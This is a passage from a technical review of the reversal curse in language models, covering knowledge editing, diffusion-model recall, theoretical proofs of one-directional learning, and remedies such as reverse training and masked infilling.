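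A later version of the paper adds newer editors. No editor that stores the fact in the model's weights or an internal memory scored above 5% on open reverse questions. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, scored 45.79% on LLaMA-2. This fits the general finding that models reverse facts in context much better than facts stored in their weights.

Edits can also fail to carry over when the order of the two names stays the same. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) edited models using prompts that name both entities and ask for the relation, such as "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". After these edits with ROME, GPT-J always gave the new relation a higher probability than the old one, by an average of 98.5 percentage points. But when the prompt gave the subject and relation and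 asked for the object, the new object was more probable in only 31% of cases. Logically equivalent questions therefore seem to need separate edits.

### Recall in models that read both ways

All the models in these tests read from left to right. Masked diffusion language models are more likely to have a single entry shared by both directions of a fact, because filling in hidden tokens trains them to predict the subject from the object as well as the object from the subject. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026) examined two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

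The researchers first traced facts the models had learned in training, using a version of causal tracing that hides tokens instead of adding noise. In LLaDA, restoring the first layer's attention and the next eight MLP layers at the subject's position recovered 94% of the answer's lost probability. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words, 84% of the first attention layer's effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The difference is large, though the margins of error are wide.

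Early attention merges the relation's wording into the subject's vector, and the MLP layers use the combined vector as their key. Guo and colleagues call this vector the factual access state. A left-to-right model can't build it in the same way when the relation comes after the subject.

The researchers then hid the subject and left the object visible. The lookup moved to the object's position, where restoring a vector in the early layers recovered more than 90% of the lost probability. The model looks up Paris in "Paris is the capital of ___" and France in "___ is the capital of France", so the key differs even though the word order is the same. Dream showed the same early pattern at the subject, but the researchers ran the swapped test only on LLaDA.

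They also measured how much the keys overlap, using α on 1,000 BAKE edits in LLaDA. They took the position in each question where α was highest:

| Question | Average α after a forward edit |
|---|---|
| Forward question, reworded | 0.61 |
| Reverse question | 0.08 |
| Question about a different subject, from another dataset | 0.03 |

A reverse question triggers only 8% of the forward edit, not much more than an unrelated question does. The low overlap between the two questions' keys comes from how the original network represents them, not from the edit, because the keys are computed in layers below the one the researchers changed.

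### Adding a second entry

Guo and colleagues next compared edits that add one entry with edits that add two. The second, reverse entry takes its key from the new object, and its value is a vector found by searching for one that makes the model output the subject. They made both entries from the same sentence, hiding a different name each time. In the most thorough version, they also hid some of the relation words so that each entry would work for more than one wording.

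| Edit | Open reverse questions, LLaDA-8B | Open reverse questions, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the forward fact | 19.9% | 18.4% |
| Forward entry only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse entries | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse entries, some relation words hidden | 63.2% | 83.6% |

In both models, the forward-only edits succeeded on about 95% of forward questions but did not change the reverse scores. Being able to answer questions in both directions did not make a fact edited in one direction available in the other.

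Adding the reverse entry accounts for about half of the total gain in LLaDA and most of it in Dream. The rest comes from covering more wordings of the relation. A reverse question changes the wording as well as the direction, so an entry tied to one wording may not match it. The number of examples doesn't explain the remaining gain, since LLaDA scored 63.8% with the same number as in the simpler two-entry edit.

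These percentages are easier to achieve than correct free answers because, as in BAKE, the model only has to prefer the new answer to the old one. The unedited models already did so in about a fifth of cases. Guo and colleagues tested free answers from edited models on another benchmark, without reverse questions, and most of the answers that were wrong before the edit were still wrong after it.

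Guo and colleagues contrast their results with published figures for left-to-right models. On GPT-J and LLaMA-2, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and BIRD raised scores on open reverse questions by less than three points. Guo and colleagues note that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and sets of edits differ. It also compares diffusion models given two entries with left-to-right models given one. With forward edits alone, the diffusion models showed no real gain either, as the score rose by 0.17 points in LLaDA and fell by 0.13 in Dream.

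Guo and colleagues say that a left-to-right model cannot natively express a reverse association. This is true when the object comes last in the sentence, but a researcher can rewrite the sentence as "The capital of England is Paris" and edit the entry for England. The advantage of diffusion models is that an editor can derive both entries from one sentence without rewriting it.

### Why one entry is not enough

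Reverse questions barely trigger the forward entry. As in the one-matrix example with Cruise and Pfeiffer, more overlap between the keys wouldn't help the model answer them, because the entry's value makes it say "England" when the answer to the reverse question is "Paris".

Guo and colleagues use this to prove that a single key-value pair can improve at most one direction, while two pairs can improve both. They assume that an edit's effect on the answer is proportional to α. Their measurements partly support this. After a forward edit, the log-probability of the new answer relative to the old one rose by 1.50 on reworded forward questions and fell by 0.03 on reverse questions. However, when they used more wordings, the effect on reworded forward questions more than doubled, although α hardly changed. They attribute the increase to a better value v.

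The proof covers only edits that add key-value pairs to a weight matrix, so it doesn't show that every network must store a fact twice. A network could represent a relation as a matrix between two entity vectors and use the same matrix to look up the fact in either direction. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links this structure to consistent edits. For LLaDA and Dream, the evidence favours two entries per fact, one for each direction. Masked training may help with reversal because it fills in both.

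This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' finding that training a masked diffusion model on one form of a fact can also help with the other. In both forms they compared, "___ is B" and "B is ___", the model has to fill in A, whereas a forward-only edit never trains it to do that.

### Are edited facts stored like learned ones?

An edit writes a fact in one step, usually in one layer, while training builds it up over many examples and can change the whole network. Training might therefore create a connection from B to A that an edit to a single MLP layer would not.

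The fine-tuning results partly address this objection. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion models for 80 steps per fact, and reverse scores fell slightly. But they trained only on forward predictions and limited how far the weights could move, so the fine-tuning was still unlike pretraining. Berglund and colleagues give a better answer for left-to-right models. They trained on 30 wordings of each fact and still found almost no reversal.

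The tracing results concern facts that LLaDA learned in pretraining, so they don't depend on edits. They show that the model starts from a different key in each direction. The weights behind the two answers may still overlap, because the same MLP matrices process every position and later layers may contribute to both answers. Adding a reverse entry is enough to improve reverse answers, but this doesn't prove that pretraining stores the fact in the same form.

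BAKE's edits also contradict facts the model has already learned. Edits about invented people would be a cleaner test, because the model would have no earlier answer to the reverse question. Researchers could also test the reverse of the fact being replaced. After changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", they could ask for the capital of France, which BAKE's reverse questions don't cover. If the model no longer answered "Paris", that would be evidence of a shared store. If it still answered "Paris", a shared store would remain possible, because the edit might have overridden the forward answer without changing the store.

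## Why does training on one direction leave the other untouched?

Whether training on a forward sentence also helps with the reverse question depends on which parameters the sentence's gradient changes.

### A loss with no term for the reverse

When a model trains on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss on her name is −log p(Pfeiffer | Cruise, mother). This loss does not include the probability of the reverse answer, p(Cruise | Pfeiffer, son). Berglund and colleagues therefore call the update "myopic", meaning that each training step only lowers the loss on the current text.

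Training on one direction could still improve the reverse answer as a side effect. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (*Generalization or Hallucination?*, 2025) fine-tuned five open models on the home cities of invented people, and included the language spoken for a fifth of them. For the rest, the models nearly always ranked the right language first, although no training sentence had stated it. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between a person's sport and their taste in music, but less reliably.

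Myopic updates can therefore spread to untrained questions. But in the language example, the person's name comes first in both the trained sentence and the test. The update would help with a reverse query only if it changed how the network processes the *other* name. Berglund and colleagues say in a footnote that their argument doesn't rule out a "meta-learning" explanation, in which a model learns to store the two halves of a fact symmetrically. A fuller explanation requires knowing which parameters the two directions share.

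### One step of gradient descent

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out for two very small models. (The 2026 study of family relations by Zhu, Liu and colleagues is a separate paper.) The simpler of the two, a bilinear model, reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random vector, and training changes only one matrix, Θ. The score for token y after token x is xᵀΘy. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

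One training step on the pair "x, then y", with learning rate η, changes the matrix by

ΔΘ = η x (y − ȳ)ᵀ

Here ȳ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step changes the two scores as follows:

forward: xᵀ ΔΘ y = η (x · x) ((y − ȳ) · y)

reverse: yᵀ ΔΘ x = η (y · x) ((y − ȳ) · x)

The forward change has a factor of x · x, the squared length of x, which is about 1. The reverse change has a factor of y · x, the overlap between the two tokens, which is zero if their vectors are at right angles. Random vectors with 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, typically overlap by about 0.04. The reverse change has roughly two factors of that size, so early in training it is about a thousandth of the forward change.

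The calculation is easiest to follow if every token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Θ is then a table with a row for each token the model reads and a column for each token it might predict. Take a vocabulary of four surnames, start the table at zero, set η to 1, and train once on "Cruise, then Pfeiffer":

| Token read | Cruise | Pfeiffer | Hawthorne | Barrington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
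| Cruise | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pfeiffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawthorne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrington | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" rises from 25% to 48%, while the probability of "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer" stays at 25%. With further steps, the first probability approaches 100% and the second stays the same. The loss on this pair depends only on the Cruise row, so its gradient is zero for every other row.

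### The theorem for the bilinear model

Zhu and colleagues gave the model n pairs, such as authors and their books. It trained on all but one of them in both orders. The remaining pair appeared only as "x₁, then y₁", and the test was to predict x₁ from y₁. Let L(t) be the average training loss at time t, and let R(t) be the reverse loss, −log p(x₁ | y₁). With high probability, at every time t,

R(t) / R(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

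ε can be arbitrarily small if the vectors have enough dimensions. If ε is 0.01 and training cuts the loss in the trained direction to a millionth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 87% of its starting value. If the model starts by giving each of 800 tokens equal probability, the probability of the right reverse answer can rise from 0.125% to at most 0.3%.

The proof requires vectors with more than 10²⁰ dimensions for ten pairs, a vocabulary of 100 tokens, ε = 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, whereas real models have thousands. Zhu and colleagues found the same failure in trained transformers with far smaller vectors, so this requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the effect itself.

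Training on other pairs in both orders doesn't help the model reverse the new ones. The theorem also covers a model that starts from a pretrained matrix, as long as it doesn't already strongly favor particular answers for the new pairs. The formula for ΔΘ shows that earlier training can affect the update only through ȳ, so the bilinear model can't learn to update both directions at once, which meta-learning would require. The theorem doesn't establish whether a larger network could. Zhu and colleagues interpret the result differently, as a model that has learned the concept of reversal but can't extend it to new facts.

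### The theorem for a one-layer transformer

The second model is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Its sentences have three tokens: "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for inverse relations such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". The model predicts the last token from the position of the arrow. By design, that position can't attend to itself, so all of its attention goes to the first name. If Y is the table of scores, the prediction is

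p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y[x₁, x₃]) / Σ exp(Y[x₁, x′])

where the sum runs over every token x′ in the vocabulary. Training on a sentence changes only the row of its first token, as in the bilinear model. In the held-out facts, the target never comes first in any training sentence, so its row stays at zero. Let M be the vocabulary size, N the number of training sentences, and c a positive constant. After enough steps t,

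trained direction: p ≥ 1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^(−c), which approaches 1

untrained direction: p ≤ 1/M, which is no better than a random guess

Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each name is a single token with its own row.
- All scores start at zero.
- Gradient descent acts directly on the table Y. In a real transformer, it acts on the vectors and matrices whose product is Y.

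The formula also omits x₂, the relation, so the relation has no effect on the answer. When Zhu and colleagues split the relation into two tokens, attention had to learn to give more weight to the name than to the common relation word. Under further assumptions, predictions in the reverse direction still stayed at chance.

In ordinary text, Pfeiffer's name would sometimes come first, for example in a sentence about where she lived. Training on that sentence would change her row, but it would raise the scores of the words that followed her name and lower the scores of all the others, including "Cruise".

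The one-row argument also applies to chains of facts. A model trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" gives C no more probability than a random guess would when asked to go directly from A to C. This matters for reversal because a network might otherwise reach A from B through intermediate lookups. The result depends on the names being unrelated. When Zhu and colleagues gave the three names in each chain a shared token, a multi-layer model learned to go directly from A to C.

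Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss rewarding both word orders, meant to force symmetry, would also teach a model trained on "John is tall" to write "tall is John". Word order carries information, and a model that ignored it would write badly.

### The reverse answer is already fixed by Bayes' theorem

The blank row doesn't mean that the model lacks the information it needs. Suppose a model has learned facts about three invented people, always with the name first, and has to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. The probabilities here are invented too:

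| Name | How often the name comes first | Probability of the description after the name | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% |
| Uriah Hawthorne | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 3% |
| Anya Forger | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 6% |

Bayes' theorem gives the last column:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) · p(name) / p(description)

Barrington is the clear answer, although her name is the rarest. Every number in the calculation comes from name-first text.

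A single forward pass doesn't perform this calculation. It would have to look up the description from each name, weight each result by how common the name is, and compare them. For 100,000 people, that means 100,000 lookups. In a score table like Θ, the relevant numbers are in the description's column, one in each name's row, but a reverse query uses the description's row. Someone outside the model can do the calculation by running the model once for each name.

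The argument from Bayes' theorem also has a logical gap, because the theorem gives the probability that a particular name came *before* the description, while answering the reverse query requires the probability that the name comes *after* it. The two agree only if facts hold in either order, and the model would have to learn that regularity.

*LEDOM* (2025) applies the same rule to whole answers, using two models. An ordinary model proposes answers, and a second model, trained to predict text from right to left, scores each answer by how well the question can be predicted from it. The second model has its own weights and was trained on 435 billion tokens.

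### Checks on deeper models

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch. The main model had 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. It trained for 3,000 epochs on 340 sentences, made up of 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of the correct answer approached 1 for the trained sentences. For the reversed sentences left out of training, it was no better than a uniform guess and sometimes fell during training.

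The result was the same with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with names of up to three tokens, and with token vectors that were either frozen or trainable. After training, the vectors for different names were still nearly at right angles to each other, as the theory assumes.

The researchers also plotted the "weights" between names and found that those for the untrained direction were close to zero. In a 24-layer model, these "weights" are the scores the whole network assigns to one name when given the other, not individual parameters. The plots confirm the one-sided behaviour but don't show where the network stores either direction. Training on 140 two-way pairs, repeated thousands of times, may also lead the model to memorise them rather than learn a rule.

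### How far the proofs reach

Wang and Sun's results clearly limit the theory. Even their one-layer transformer, which had one learned vector per entity, could reverse facts. Its mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.82 when 2,500 entities appeared in two-way facts to 0.96 when 100,000 did.

Unlike the theorem's model, that model is a complete GPT-2-type block with an MLP layer, and its entity vectors could change during training. It was also trained on six pairs of inverse relations, so a test entity usually came first in some facts and second in others, whereas the theorem's target never comes first.

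Learned vectors break the one-row argument if the model uses the same vector to read a name and to predict it. In the bilinear model, a forward step would then also move the target's vector y by η(1 − p)Θᵀx, where p is the current probability of y after x. That movement alone changes the reverse score by

η (1 − p) xᵀΘΘx

This is zero when Θ is zero. After training on other facts has changed Θ, it can be positive, for example if Θ is symmetric and Θx is not zero, so earlier training can affect how much a forward step helps the reverse. But shared vectors are not sufficient. Wang and Sun's models with two-token names failed whether or not they used the same token vectors for input and output.

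Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. One, which Grosse and colleagues also proposed, is that a model processes a name it reads in its lower layers but predicts that name in its upper layers.

The other reason is interference between similar names. A network has to compute the vector for a two-token name from shared weights. Let α and β be the patterns of neurons that fire for persons a and b, and let gₐ and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to their vectors. One step then changes a's vector by

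Δa = −η (α · α) gₐ − η (α · β) g_b

The last term is zero when the two patterns don't overlap, as with single-token names that have separate vectors. But if two people share a first name, learning about one also changes what the model stores about the other. This overlap could make a general rule of reversal harder to learn, but it doesn't explain why the reverse association is missing at first.

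Zhu and colleagues also simplify the attention layer by merging its value and output matrices, which are normally separate. Huang and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, later found that a one-layer transformer with separate matrices could learn to infer a person's language from their city, while a version with merged matrices could not. The two versions can represent the same functions, so they differ in how they learn. Huang and colleagues warn theorists to check whether merging suits the task. Separate matrices alone don't make reversal work, since Ma and colleagues proved that forward-only training still leaves all the candidate sources tied.

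No theorem here covers a deep transformer with learned vectors and names that span several tokens. Zhu and colleagues leave multi-layer models and longer names to future work.

### Which premises the theory supports

The weak version of the text-order explanation requires that the network doesn't convert one order into the other by itself. The theorems show that this follows from ordinary training in two simple models, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Both provide much less evidence about the strong version's premise, that enough two-way facts would teach a model to reverse the rest. In the bilinear model, two-way facts about other pairs can't help, however many there are. Wang and Sun's one-layer results suggest that they can help in a model with more flexible representations.

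For the lookup explanation, the theory supports the fifth premise of Nanda's argument, that training on "A is B" strengthens the connection from A to B but doesn't change the parameters for the reverse connection. This premise is exactly true if names have fixed vectors at right angles to each other, but at best approximately true if the two directions share trainable parts.

The proofs cover only particular training sets and very simple networks, so they don't establish the strong lookup claim that only direct training can fill the reverse entry. Models that can answer both ways may still usually store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the MLP representations of facts in models that had learned both directions through masked training, and found that a forward fact and its reverse remained far apart.

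## Does adding reversed text fix the problem?

If a forward sentence trains only the forward direction, an obvious remedy is to add text in which the target comes first. Researchers have produced such text by flipping documents mechanically, rearranging the phrases within sentences, and asking a language model to write proper reverse statements. All three methods can greatly improve reversal accuracy for facts the new text covers.

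### One sentence, six reversals

The table shows what each method could do to one sentence. Slashes mark chunk boundaries, and the token row is correct only if the tokeniser splits "Pfeiffer" in two.

| Method | Training text |
|---|---|
| None | Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. |
| Token reversal | . eiffer Pf Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
| Word reversal | . Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
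| Entity-preserving reversal | . Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise |
| Random-segment reversal | Lee Pfeiffer. / born to Mary / Tom Cruise was |
| Semantic-aware permutation | Mary Lee Pfeiffer / was born to / Tom Cruise |
| Reversal written by a model | Mary Lee Pfeiffer gave birth to Tom Cruise. |

The first four methods are versions of what Golovneva and colleagues call reverse training. The model trains on the reversed texts alongside the originals, and still predicts from left to right. Entity-preserving reversal needs a separate program to find the names. Random-segment reversal avoids this by cutting the text into chunks of random length, up to a chosen maximum. It makes new cuts each time the text is used in training.

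In semantic-aware permutation training, an assistant model splits each sentence into names and phrases. The main model then trains on these chunks in their original, reversed or shuffled order, each with a probability of one third. The reversed version in the table is false when read as ordinary English, so the researchers put tags around rearranged sentences to set them apart. Only the last method rewrites the relation as well as changing the order.

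### Order of names or choice of relation word?

Rearranging words without rewriting the relation can work only if the order of the names is the main obstacle. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* tested this by varying the name order and the relation separately. The researchers fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B on 1,513 real pairs of celebrities and parents, using one of four sentence formats for each copy. They then asked eight kinds of question with different relation words, four giving the child's name and four giving the parent's.

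In the table, C is the child and P the parent. Each figure is an average over four kinds of question.

| Training sentence | Ordinary training, same name order | Ordinary training, reversed order | Permutation training, same name order | Permutation training, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's father is P | 96.5% | 6.3% | 96.2% | 95.3% |
| C is P's child | 84.9% | 1.4% | 83.7% | 93.8% |
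| P is C's father | 97.5% | 3.4% | 89.2% | 85.7% |
| P's child is C | 98.9% | 0.9% | 96.4% | 80.4% |

After ordinary training, the relation word mattered much less than the order of the names. It did have a clear effect after training on "C is P's child", when accuracy fell to between 63% and 79% on questions that asked for a father or mother. The word "child" doesn't reveal whether P is the father or the mother, so the training sentence lacked information those questions required.

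Permutation training raised accuracy in the reversed order to at least 80% in every format. The training text had included all the tested facts with their names in that order, though often in scrambled sentences. The method doesn't increase the number of training sentences, but an assistant model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, has to process all of them first. Forward recall fell by 0.3 to 8.2 percentage points. On the question-and-answer instructions from Berglund and colleagues' Experiment 3, reversal accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, while forward accuracy fell from 100% to 90%.

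### Why names have to stay intact

Flipping every token or word often fails. The permutation researchers tried token reversal on the same celebrity pairs, and accuracy in the reversed order stayed below 20%. Golovneva and colleagues found out why with a toy dataset of 10,000 pairs of invented entities, whose names consisted of two, three or five code words. The training text stated every pair in the forward order and half of them in the other order too. The test asked for the missing reverses:

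| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to two words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal teaches the model to produce "Cruise Tom" after "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". An ordinary reverse query contains "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and its answer starts with "Tom". The model therefore has to convert between each name and its backward form, which is harder for longer names. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model struggles with this conversion.

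Biographies show the effect of name order more directly. Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented people, giving the model all six facts about a person and asking for the name. After training with word reversal, the model gave the correct last name 99.3% of the time but never the correct full name. After training with entity-preserving reversal, it gave the correct full name 99.0% of the time but the last name alone only 0.3%. The model could produce a name only by starting with the part that came first in its training text, which fits Nanda's account of how models produce multi-token names.

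Reversed training text helps with longer answers only if it keeps longer chunks in their original word order. Golovneva's team fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' dataset of fictitious people. Entity-preserving reversal, which keeps names intact but reverses the word order of descriptions, raised reversal accuracy from 0.0% to 85.0% when the answer was a name, but only from 2.3% to 5.7% when it was a description. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens, while leaving each segment intact, gave 96.3% for names and 70.7% for descriptions. With a maximum of five tokens, the figures fell to 52.3% and 10.7%.

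The permutation researchers reached a similar conclusion by replacing their assistant's phrases with fixed-length chunks. On the instruction data, reversal accuracy was 52% with five-word chunks and 87% with phrases. For people's names, though, fixed chunks of four or five words did about as well as phrases, so the assistant is mainly useful when the answer is long.

### Reversing a pretraining corpus

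Fine-tuning can add a few reversed facts, but most of the facts a language model can produce come from its pretraining text. Adding a reversed copy of that text takes more compute, because it doubles the training for each document.

In the biography experiment, entity-preserving reversal did not visibly reduce accuracy on forward questions, which stayed at or above 99.5%. Reversal accuracy fell to 87.8% when the model received only three facts about a person, and was zero when it received only a birth date. These figures are for models trained on biographies and questions together. When the questions came only after pretraining, reversal accuracy with three facts was 23.9%.

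The training data included reversed biographies of all the tested people, but no ordinary reverse questions about them. The model therefore had to use facts from backward text to answer questions in normal English, which it could do once the names were in the right order.

For a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on real text. The reverse-trained models processed one trillion tokens in each direction. One comparison model processed the same trillion tokens forward only, so it had the same data but half the training. The other processed two trillion tokens forward, so it had the same amount of training but twice the data. The researchers gave each model ten tries at questions about celebrities and their parents:

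| Pretraining | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only, same data | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Forward only, same computation | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Token reversal | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48.1 |
| Word reversal, with names intact in 5% of the reversed text | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8 |

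With the same data, reverse training raised the average score on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning by 0.1 to 1.3 points. With the same computation, it scored 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than training on new text. It could therefore suit a developer who is running out of text, but it slightly lowers scores for one who is short of computing power.

The gain on celebrity questions is clear but modest. Even the best model named the celebrity for only about one parent in ten, although its accuracy was still rising when training ended. The forward-only models did badly in both directions, and no worse from parent to celebrity than from celebrity to parent. The experiment therefore shows that reversed text improves recall from the parent's name, but not that it closes a gap between the two directions. Any document that linked a celebrity to a parent also appeared backward, so the experiment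 tests recall of facts seen in reverse.

### Reversals written by a language model

Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, so they can write the missing training text themselves. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model one training sentence at a time and asked for everything that followed from it. The prompt included worked examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". A second prompt supplied the whole dataset and asked what followed from one document, given the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original text and the generated sentences.

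Reversal accuracy rose nearly to the maximum on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning had failed, though the model only had to choose the right name from four. The added text also helped with comparisons between nonsense words and with reversals in the dataset about categories of animals and objects. As with the other methods, the model improved after training on text that could state the tested facts in reverse, but here that text was ordinary English.

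The new sentences worked better as separate training examples than together in one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that once a document has stated a fact, the model can easily predict a rewording of it and so learns less from the rewording. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model learns little about recalling a name from a fact when the name has already appeared in the text.

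The main drawback is the computation needed to write the extra text, especially when the prompt includes the whole dataset. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Latent learning* that the developer or the model also has to guess which inferences will be useful later. The added text did no obvious harm and improved answers to reworded forward questions about categories. However, these experiments used small artificial datasets, so the effect on a model's general abilities is less certain than for reverse training.

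### Do reversed facts help with the others?

Both the text-order and lookup explanations predict that these methods will work, so their success doesn't favour either one. Wang and Sun say that rearranging text in this way avoids the problem without solving it, because the model still doesn't store the two directions of a fact as one piece of knowledge.

A better test of the strong text-order version is whether training on some facts in both orders helps a model reverse the others. Berglund and colleagues' auxiliary examples didn't help, but there were few of them. The toy dataset had more, with 5,000 pairs in both orders. After ordinary training, the model couldn't reverse any of the other 5,000.

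In a control experiment with far more text, Golovneva and colleagues took the model that had processed a trillion tokens in each direction and fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on facts about fictitious people. Its reversal accuracy was 0.0% for names and 0.3% for descriptions, so pretraining on a huge amount of backward text had not taught it to reverse new facts. When they used entity-preserving reversal for the fine-tuning as well, accuracy on names rose to 78.3%. The experiment is an imperfect test of the text-order explanation because the model may treat backward text as a separate language, and most of that text also had its names reversed.

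Newer experiments used proper reverse statements, and ordinary next-token training still failed. The share of facts shown in both directions ranged from 40% to 99% across the datasets that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, and training failed on all of them. The 99% dataset came from *Latent learning*, where Lampinen and colleagues had also put both directions of a fact side by side in one eighth of the training examples. Neither these examples nor much larger training batches enabled their model to reverse facts stored in its weights.

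Wang and Sun's models with one learned vector per entity are an exception. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports another, with names made of several words. The researchers invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained transformers from scratch on sentences about how the members of each family were related. For half of the families, the text included all eight relations, such as "son", "husband" and "mother". For the other half, it left out the father and mother relations. The model had to infer, for example, that Julian's mother was Ebony from a sentence saying that Julian was Ebony's son.

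The researchers trained 27 models, using three random seeds at each of nine levels of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, which can discourage the model from memorising facts one by one. All 27 models learned the training text perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed on the missing relations. At higher levels, some models answered almost perfectly while others still failed. These levels are unusually high. By comparison, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained their biography models with a weight decay of 0.03.

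The family test was easier than most reversal tests in two ways. All members of a family had the same middle and last names, so the question narrowed the answer to ten people. A model that used only the family and the relation, and not the individual's first name, would still be right about a third of the time. Each training document also listed a family's facts in shuffled order, so a child's name often came before the parent's. The model was therefore sometimes trained to predict parents' names when their children's names were already in the text, although never in answer to "mother" or "father".

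Even so, near-perfect accuracy is well above what guessing within the family would give, so it is evidence against the strong lookup version, though the shuffled documents weaken that evidence. The result is also evidence against the strong text-order version, because models trained on the same text succeeded or failed depending on weight decay and random seed. Two-way facts may be able to teach reversal, but the balance of orders in the text can't be the whole cause. A cleaner experiment would put each fact in its own document and give the members of a family unrelated names.

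## Does changing what the model must predict fix it, with the same text?

Reversing the text changes both the order of the names and which name the model has to predict from the other. Masked training keeps every sentence in its original order and changes only what the model must predict. If it hides "Tom Cruise" in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model has to produce his name from hers.

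### Blank infilling

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* compares two ways of training the same language model, GLM, on the same text. One is next-token prediction. The other is blank infilling, which cuts a span out of the text and trains the model to write it back one token at a time, using the text on both sides of the gap. The training text was Berglund and colleagues' dataset of invented people, and the tested facts always gave the name before the description.

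| Model | Training | Description from name (forward) | Name from description (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 67.3% | 0.0% |
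| Llama, 7 billion parameters | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Llama can't normally fill gaps in this way, because its attention layers only use earlier tokens. BICO, the researchers' method, removes this limit during fine-tuning. Llama has never had to handle a token that lies ahead, so BICO treats a token five places ahead as if it were five places behind. It hides 15% of the tokens for the model to fill in. About half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, so that the model can still continue a text. After fine-tuning, Llama goes back to reading from left to right, so it needs the text on both sides of a gap only while it learns the fact.

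Neither method worked for facts stated with the description first, where the reverse query gives the name and asks for the description. BICO made the correct description more probable but hardly changed the share of exact matches. The researchers suggest that models learn in pretraining that many descriptions can fit one person, which makes it harder to produce the right one. BICO's gains on other reversed tasks were also small. On maths problems that give the answer and ask for one of the original numbers, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

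### The factorization curse

*The Factorization Curse* treats the reversal curse as one case of a more general failure. The rules of probability allow the probability of a text to be split up in any order. For a text of two tokens,

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

The probability of a text can be written as a product of token probabilities in any order. Each such product is a factorization, and left-to-right training fits only one of them. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten tokens. A model has the factorization curse if it gives a text a different probability when it predicts the tokens in an order other than the one it trained on.

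The obvious remedy is to train on every order. The researchers show that averaging over all orders amounts to hiding a random share of the tokens, drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, and predicting them from the rest, which they call uniform-rate masking. Older masked models such as Google's BERT instead hide a fixed share, usually 15%.

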